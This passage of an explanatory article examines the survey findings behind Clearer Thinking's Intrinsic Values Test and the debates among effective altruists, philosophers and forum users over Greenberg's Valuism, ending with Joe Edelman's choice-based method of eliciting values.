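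The age results are less reliable. Older people gave higher ratings to truth (0.21), spirituality (0.18), happiness (0.17), virtue (0.17) and non-suffering (0.14), and younger people gave higher ratings to pleasure (0.21). Only the results for truth and pleasure meet the stricter threshold.

The correlations with age may also partly reflect politics, and vice versa, because they lack the adjustments that Greenberg made in 2018. If age and conservatism correlated at 0.2 in this sample, adjusting for age would reduce the correlation between pleasure and progressivism from 0.18 to about 0.14, but the one between spirituality and conservatism only from 0.49 to 0.47.

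The statements within a category mostly leaned the same way politically. All four purity statements leaned conservative, for instance, and all six freedom statements leaned progressive. Virtue was the exception. Five of its ten statements had correlations of at least 0.1, all in the conservative direction, while four leaned very slightly progressive. Conservatives gave higher ratings to some virtues, but not all.

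Clearer Thinking warned that any value is hard to phrase in a culturally neutral way. Besides its caveats about spirituality and freedom, it suggested that different wording could have made the diversity statements appeal more to conservatives. One of them is about a diverse range of people in workplaces, colleges and government, which comes close to describing a progressive policy. A statement about small towns keeping their own traditions might have produced a different correlation.

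The article also suggests that each side may see the other as unethical because their values don't overlap. For example, conservatives' relative lack of interest in nature might bother progressives, and progressives' relative lack of interest in religion might bother conservatives. That is possible, but the correlations don't show how much either side cares, and both could rate nature highly, with progressives rating it a little higher. Happiness, truth and non-suffering aren't among the nine political categories, so the two sides may hardly differ on some of the values that matter most to people.

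The best reason to believe the broad pattern is that it appeared in both surveys. Conservatives leaned towards religion and progressives towards nature and human diversity, while older people leaned towards truth and younger people towards pleasure. The 2018 conservative list also included humanity not being replaced by a more intelligent life form, which resembles the purity statement about radically new life forms. The two surveys used different scales and mostly different wording, so the same fluke is unlikely to have occurred in both. They could still share a bias, because Greenberg used the same platform for the 2019 study and for the Mechanical Turk part of the 2018 one.

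### The people who finished the test

Clearer Thinking's largest sample is 2,106 people who finished the Intrinsic Values Test itself. Greenberg and Ace use these answers to illustrate that most people have more than one intrinsic value, and they report that almost everyone has some that aren't just about themselves. Feeling happy is again one of the most common intrinsic values.

With a sample of 2,106, the random error in a percentage is about two percentage points, but the respondents chose to take part and may differ from people who didn't. They found a self-improvement website, wanted to know their intrinsic values and stayed for about 20 minutes. Greenberg and Ace present the results as values that "westerners" have, but visitors to one site are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

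Overlapping statements also make intrinsic values hard to count. Someone who cares only about happiness and suffering could sincerely endorse happiness for themselves, for people they know and for people everywhere, and little suffering for those three groups and for animals. The test would count these as seven intrinsic values, while most philosophers would count one or two. A statement counts even if the person rates it only "slightly important".

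The finding that almost everyone values something beyond themselves has a similar weakness, because a long questionnaire gives people many chances to say yes. If someone had no such values but had a 5% chance of ticking each statement by mistake, they would have a 64% chance of ticking at least one of 20 statements. Mistakes can't explain the whole result, though. In 2018, 60% of the people who weren't effective altruists valued humans being kind to each other, and occasional mistakes wouldn't produce a figure that high for a single statement.

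Clearer Thinking's September 2023 article could easily mislead readers about how this sample relates to the earlier one. After presenting the common values of the 2,106 people, it introduces the 2018 lists for politics, gender and age with the words "We also ran a study." It leaves out the date, the sample size and the effective altruism lists, so readers can't tell that the comparisons come from 215 people, most of them at least partly effective altruists. The article also labels the political lists as applying to the US, although some of the 2018 respondents came from Facebook and could have lived elsewhere.

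### Does anyone value harm for its own sake?

On Clearer Thinking's podcast in 2025, Greenberg said that the thousands of values people submitted when his team was making the categories had shown little evidence of inherently harmful intrinsic values, such as wanting to create suffering or chaos for its own sake. He thought that people with such values might exist but must be incredibly rare. He later told Zappable, in *Spencer Greenberg on Valuism and the 12 Psychological Levers*, that "nobody, or almost nobody, has truly harmful intrinsic values" and that people do bad things because of how they pursue their values. But he thinks that some people have no intrinsic value against harming others, and that this makes them more dangerous.

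Self-report is a poor way to look for harmful values, such as wanting others to suffer. Many people will admit anonymously to cheating on a partner, but wanting others to suffer is much worse to admit, and people may hide it even from themselves. The people who send their values to Clearer Thinking are also unlikely to be typical of those who enjoy cruelty. A rare value could also be missing by chance. Even if 3,000 honest people chosen at random had each submitted their values and none was harmful, as many as one in 1,000 people could still hold a harmful value, which would be more than 200,000 American adults. The finished test can't show whether people hold such values either, because none of the 49 statements that Clearer Thinking has published describes harming anyone.

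Greenberg's definition also excludes some of the people one would most want to count. On the 2025 podcast, his interviewer asked about someone who gets pleasure from hurting or killing. If that person would lose interest once it stopped being enjoyable, their intrinsic value is their own pleasure, which is harmless in itself and which most people share. Hurting others is only a means to that pleasure, so a sadist might have no harmful intrinsic values under this definition.

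Revenge is a more likely example of a harmful intrinsic value. People can want someone who wronged them to suffer even if the suffering deters nobody and they never learn of it. One of Greenberg's 2018 statements, "That those who do bad things are punished", comes close, and enough people reported it as an intrinsic value that it appeared on both the conservative and the male lists. Whether it counts as harmful depends on one's ethics. Someone who believes in retribution thinks deserved punishment is good, while someone who thinks all suffering is bad would see a wish for punishment that helps nobody as a wish for harm.

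## How effective altruists and rationalists have argued over it

Greenberg's 2018 talk at EA Global was partly an argument with his audience. Many effective altruists are drawn to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves, summed impartially over all conscious beings. Greenberg told them they probably had several intrinsic values, and he described three pairs of imagined worlds so they could check. He asked people to raise a hand if they thought World A was better and put a hand on their shoulder if they didn't.

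| What differs | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Three people and 30 units of happiness, all of it one person's | Three people sharing 29.9 units equally |
| Truth | 30 units each, because a machine convinces everyone that they are winning the Nobel Prize every second | 29.9 units each, in a nice place where people's beliefs are mostly accurate |
| Harm | 30 units each, because someone brutally harmed many people and this caused slightly more happiness than harm | 29.9 units each, without the harm |

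The audience disagreed about the first pair, and Greenberg saw more people reject World A in the second. A hedonic utilitarian has to choose World A every time because it has the larger total.

Someone who prefers the equal world in the first pair therefore isn't judging by total happiness. They may value equality for its own sake, or they may care only about happiness but give extra weight to people who have little of it, a view called prioritarianism. If they score each life by the square root of its happiness, World A scores √30 + 0 + 0, or about 5.5, and World B scores 3 × √9.97, or about 9.5, so they would strongly prefer World B without valuing equality.

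They may also have misread Greenberg's units, which already measure how happy people are. Someone who feels that the thirtieth unit must be worth less than the first may be thinking of something more like income, where an extra thousand dollars does less good for a rich person than for a poor one.

The sacrifice is also only a third of one per cent of the happiness. A person could prefer World B because of a value so weak that it matters only when the two worlds are almost equally happy. To measure the value's strength, Greenberg could have kept lowering World B's happiness until people changed their minds. In the Nobel Prize pair, someone who still prefers accurate beliefs at 25 units each, but not at 20, values those beliefs at between 5 and 10 units per person.

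The third pair resembles Greenberg's own change of mind. When he thought of himself as a utilitarian, he would have been more comfortable doing harm if later benefits outweighed it. By 2018 he thought he had a fundamental value against causing substantial harm, and he suggested that effective altruists could also see veganism as an expression of that value.

### Valuism and the claim that only utility matters

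Greenberg developed Valuism after he stopped believing in objective moral truth and began to wonder what it meant to say he "should" maximise utility. He and Ace think "You should do X" makes sense only with a goal attached, as in "You should do X if you want Y", and a person's intrinsic values can supply the goals. They argue that the emphasis on effective methods follows from this, because anyone who values having more of something has a reason to prefer methods that produce more of it. Ace co-wrote the essays but isn't a Valuist herself.

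In *Should Effective Altruists be Valuists instead of utilitarians?*, Greenberg and Ace make three claims about effective altruists who say that only utility matters. The first is that these people value other things too. Greenberg and Ace argue that evolution selected brains for survival, and that a purely utilitarian brain would have lost out to other kinds 50,000 years ago. They also ask whether the reader would let a loved one suffer terribly for a 1% chance of saving 101 strangers from the same suffering. A hedonic utilitarian should accept, because this spares 1.01 strangers on average while one person suffers. They suspect that few people would feel it was a good trade.

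The evolutionary argument is good evidence that people start out with several values, but weaker evidence that years of reflection couldn't leave someone with only one. Greenberg and Ace admit they can't prove that no such person exists.

One hedonist on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, accepted that people have preferences that conflict with hedonism but called those preferences irrational. The commenter argued that if a woman prefers counting blades of grass to seeing a film she would enjoy, her friends should try to talk her into seeing the film. The commenter believes in objective moral truth and thinks philosophers should tell people what they ought to think, so a survey of people's actual views wouldn't change this position.

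The philosopher Tyler John, a utilitarian, gave a different reply in *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian*, a Clearer Thinking podcast episode from August 2025. He thinks many things seem valuable in themselves only because they usually come with happiness. His example is a successful person who spends their last days on a remote island and never learns that their life's work has collapsed. John isn't sure this is bad for them, which suggests to him that happiness may have been what mattered. Greenberg agreed that many of our values come down to happiness and suffering, but not that all of them do.

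Greenberg raised a problem about risk in the same conversation. A gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the happiness in the world and a 49% chance of destroying the world has an expected value of 1.02 times the present total, so someone who maximises expected happiness should take it every time it is offered. After ten rounds the expected total is 22% higher, but the world has about a one in 840 chance of still existing. Most people would refuse to play even once. John replied that this is a difficulty for anyone who makes decisions under risk, and that the alternatives have ugly results of their own, such as caring greatly about a 1% chance of something wonderful and not at all about a 0.99% chance. If he is right, a person who refuses the gamble may just dislike risk, and could still value nothing but happiness.

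### Does denying other values cause burnout?

Second, Greenberg and Ace claim that people who try to suppress their other values can burn out. Greenberg has seen this happen "quite a few times", and the essay links to one person's account of it. Greenberg predicts that effective altruists who became Valuists would be happier and would still devote much of their time to improving the world, because impartial happiness would remain the strongest of their universal values.

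Several commenters on the forum answered that utilitarians can already justify looking after themselves. The hedonist felt comfortable investing in their own happiness and that of loved ones because this reduces burnout. The user dan.pandori also treated their own mental health as a means to doing more good, and added that utilitarians can't pretend to be soulless robots.

This reply works as long as time off improves later work enough to make up for the hours lost. But suppose a friend is dying, and sitting with them will leave the visitor too sad to work well for a month. A Valuist can go simply because the friend matters to them, while a utilitarian has to find some benefit large enough to justify the visit, or go and feel that it was a lapse. Greenberg's worry about burnout is most plausible for people who often face such cases and take the theory literally. It is unclear how many such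 people there are, since he offers personal observations and no comparison of burnout rates.

### Can someone be a utilitarian without objective morality?

The third claim is that moral anti-realists, who don't believe in objective moral truths, are usually incoherent when they say that only total happiness matters. Moral realists can say that they value many things but have a duty to put utility first. Greenberg and Ace argue that anti-realists can't appeal to such a duty. In a Twitter poll by Greenberg, more than half of the effective altruists who responded said they weren't moral realists.

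Commenting on the essay, John pointed out that philosophers have already proposed several answers. Fictionalists think it can make sense to talk as if there were moral truths even though there are none. Others think that "oughts" can exist even if they are only mental attitudes. A person might also endorse only some of their values, and sensibly act only on the ones they endorse. Or they might value many things but find that utilitarian considerations dominate, because welfare matters so much to people and effective altruism gives them so much power to improve it. This last answer gives up the claim that only utility matters, and is close to Greenberg's prediction about what Valuist effective altruists would do.

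Greenberg replied that he was writing about what effective altruists actually believe. Greenberg and Ace report that few of the people Greenberg talked to could explain how they combined utilitarianism with anti-realism, and that their explanations usually differed. He didn't recall any non-philosophers using the defences on John's list. He also pointed John to a longer essay where he discusses such objections. John skimmed it and thought it looked pretty good, but said he had taken the shorter post to be about whether these positions are true. Greenberg agreed to make the post clearer.

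John had the stronger argument. A position can be coherent even if most people who hold it defend it badly, just as most people who believe the earth orbits the sun couldn't prove it. Greenberg's conversations support the narrower claim that many effective altruists haven't worked out how their beliefs fit together.

### From "I value it" to "I ought to promote it"

The hedonist on the forum also objected that caring about something isn't a reason to act on it. "I ought to promote truth, beauty and my friends' happiness" doesn't follow from "I value them" without another premise, such as "People ought to promote whatever they intrinsically value." A realist can reject that premise, and Greenberg, as an anti-realist, can't claim it is objectively true.

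Greenberg and Ace say that there is "no moral imperative to be a Valuist". In their view, people who don't create more of what they intrinsically value aren't necessarily wrong, immoral or irrational, but just end up with less of what they consider fundamentally valuable.

This protects Valuism from the objection but also limits its use against utilitarians. An anti-realist might value happiness, truth and her friends, but decide to work only for happiness. Greenberg can warn her that she will create less of what she values and may burn out. If she understands this and still prefers to live that way, he has no further argument, unless she also says that morality requires it.

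Valuing something may also differ from wanting to create as much of it as possible. Greenberg counts being honest among his own intrinsic values. Suppose he could avoid telling five lies next year by telling one today. Following "create more honesty" would seem to mean telling the lie, but many people who value honesty would refuse.

Linengrass, another forum user, liked the simplicity of Valuism but noticed that a Valuist could be a terrible person who wants the world to suffer, in which case advice to be effective would make things worse. Even if such people are as rare as Greenberg thinks, people who don't mind hurting others could use the same advice to do more damage. Valuism offers no basis for calling any of them morally wrong, though other people can still act on their own values to stop them. Linengrass also suggested that culture and imitation sometimes produce better results for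 society than individuals following their own interpretations of value.

### Is Valuism just a broader utilitarianism?

In a July 2023 discussion of the finished essays, dan.pandori argued that Valuism redefines utilitarianism. The user said their own "utility function" already includes happiness, suffering, beauty and curiosity, and that most of the utilitarians they have talked to are preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy preferences rather than maximise happiness. Another user, Brad West, replied that dan.pandori was the one redefining utilitarianism, since it usually means maximising the happiness and wellbeing of conscious beings.

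Both have a point, because "utility" has several meanings. In decision theory, a utility function can describe whatever an agent is trying to achieve, and one commenter on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, gave the example of an agent that maximises paperclips. A Valuist's aims can take this form:

utility = *w*₁ × happiness + *w*₂ × truth + *w*₃ × beauty + …

The weights (the *w*s) come from that person's own mind, so two Valuists may have different aims. Hedonic utilitarians all have the same aim, which is to maximize everyone's happiness minus everyone's suffering. Greenberg told the LessWrong commenter that he meant utility in this second sense.

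He also denied that Valuism has much in common with preference utilitarianism, and gave two reasons. First, preferences differ from intrinsic values, since a person may prefer Cheetos to nachos without intrinsically valuing Cheetos. Second, a preference utilitarian counts everybody's preferences impartially. Suppose someone loves beauty but lives in a town where nobody else cares about it. As a preference utilitarian, they would count that love as one preference among thousands, while as a Valuist they could spend their weekends making the town beautiful.

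Valuism drew little discussion on LessWrong. The longest objection came from Roman Leventov, who posted it on both forums. Drawing on how engineers train AI systems, he argued that values are labels people give themselves while reflecting, and that nobody can separate intrinsic values from instrumental ones because intrinsic values also serve each other. He worried that Valuists would pursue the labels at the expense of good behaviour. The only earlier LessWrong writing he linked to was *Scientism vs. people*, on the possibility of a natural ethics. He did not link to the site's older discussions of terminal values.

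Greenberg replied that Leventov was using "values" to mean something else. That answers part of the objection, and intrinsic values can serve each other and still be intrinsic. But the worry about labels remains, because a person who lists seven values and organises their life around them may neglect an eighth they failed to notice.

### What people value and what they endorse

The argument over Valuism advanced most in the 2025 podcast, because John had changed his mind and was now an anti-realist too. When he calls utilitarianism true, he means that it best expresses his considered values and that he recommends it to others. He came to this view over ten years of working through arguments and thought experiments, and he joked that the real argument for utilitarianism is a philosophy PhD. He gave Greenberg a one in 20 chance of becoming a utilitarian after the same training.

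Greenberg asked whether John really valued a loved one's happiness no more than an equal amount of happiness in an insect. John said that three years earlier he would have answered that people should donate their organs to maggots, which would enjoy eating them. He now thinks he probably held that view in bad faith. He had argued for utilitarianism by assuming that he should do whatever he endorses after careful reasoning, and he had come to doubt that assumption. His partner's death in 2022 sped up this change. He found that he cared about preserving her agency and pursuing things she had wanted to pursue, which made little sense on utilitarian grounds. He now describes the utilitarian part of himself and the rest as "roommates in the same brain".

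One answer in John's forum comment was that it could make sense to act only on values you endorse. By 2025 he was questioning that idea, which brought him closer to Greenberg. But he still thought that rational endorsement was more than another intrinsic value, and Greenberg couldn't see what it was based on. A proof of utilitarianism could have supported the endorsement, but John said that he had none, and that a person who dislikes the conclusion of a moral argument can always reject a premise. By endorsement he meant a distinctive mental process of considering moral arguments and feeling a "warm glow" of agreement, which sounded to Greenberg like an intrinsic value.

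The label matters less than how much authority endorsement has. If it is one value among many, a person should weigh it against love, beauty and comfort, and it will sometimes be outweighed, but if it is a judgement about which values to live by, it can rule some of them out. John suggested that people may have higher-level values of this kind, about what sort of person to be and how to reason about morality, which could lead them to reject Valuism. Greenberg answered that people can take Valuism or leave it, though he admitted that this let him off "a little too easily", and they didn't settle the question.

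### Criticism of the test itself

People have argued far less about the test than about Valuism. None of the commenters in the forum discussions mentions it, and the most direct criticism came from John on the podcast. He called the test an important project but suspected that it was "kind of a shallow way" to find intrinsic values, though he acknowledged that he hadn't looked at it for a long time. He said that as a first-year student at a Christian college, he would have reported that he intrinsically valued only God and that homosexuality was intrinsically disgusting. By the end of his degree, he was a utilitarian, a vegan and an animal rights activist.

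Greenberg accepted that people can make mistakes on the test, but said in its defence that it corrects misunderstandings before people take it and has them consider each value separately. He thinks this is better than what the vast majority of people do, which is probably true but a low standard.

They agreed that reflection can change people's answers radically. Greenberg said one reason is that a value may depend on a factual belief, as when someone who values worshipping God stops believing that God exists. Another is that people who have spent years doing what others wanted may mistake others' values for their own. He had also said in 2018 that thought experiments can expose "bugs" in a value system, for example when someone who thinks suffering is bad has never considered how much worse it is for 1,000 people to suffer than for one.

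John noticed that, by his younger self's values, he should never have taken the ethics classes, because they led him away from what he valued then. A Valuist should be glad he took them if they corrected a mistake about his values, but if they replaced his values with new ones, a Valuist who wanted to serve the old ones had a reason to stay away. In 2018 Greenberg advised people to reflect deeply and not to go "all in" on a value that is still changing, but that advice doesn't settle whether a student should enrol.

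### Joe Edelman's alternative

Joe Edelman, who co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, takes a different approach to finding out what people value, which is to ask about their choices. In Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), he told Greenberg that he looks for "sources of meaning", which are ways of living that people find meaningful, such as being honest or exploring ideas. As a reality check, someone who says they value courage should be able to point to a courageous choice that felt meaningful. He also thinks values depend on context, so some matter to a person only once they become a parent or a doctor.

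Edelman and Greenberg differ on what counts as an intrinsic value. Edelman sees a spectrum from instrumental to intrinsic, with having a spouse somewhere in the middle. In his view, people want a set of ways of relating to someone, but a life partner is in practice the best way to get them all together. Greenberg would count only the ways of relating as intrinsic values, as in the case of Brian and his marriage.

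Edelman's team used a grant from OpenAI to try his method on more than 500 Americans, to help decide how ChatGPT should respond in difficult situations, such as when a stressed parent has a child who won't do their homework. A chatbot spent about eight minutes asking each participant what they would consider important, then summarised the value on a card. Participants next saw other people's cards, with made-up stories about someone moving from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Many people who had started with rewards or strict routines agreed that it was wiser to find out first what was troubling the child. Edelman said the team had to discard only about 3% of these comparisons because participants disagreed too much or there was too little data.

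That level of agreement is high for a sample split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, but the method encourages it. The chatbot rewrote contentious answers in more relatable language, and the team showed comparisons only to people who could relate to the values in them. Agreeing that one value is wiser than another in a given situation is also weak evidence of how much a person cares about either. Greenberg suggested that people may recognise the worth of a value they don't hold strongly.

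His counterexample was longevity. Some people he knows think that dying instantly and painlessly would be the worst thing that could happen to them, while others would mind only the effects on the people left behind. Edelman doubted that this was a difference in values in his sense, because he couldn't identify a meaningful choice that went with it. Under Greenberg's definition, a person can value going on living for its own sake even if they never have to make a choice that reveals it. Edelman's interviews could easily fail to reveal this, whereas a questionnaire can include a direct question about it.
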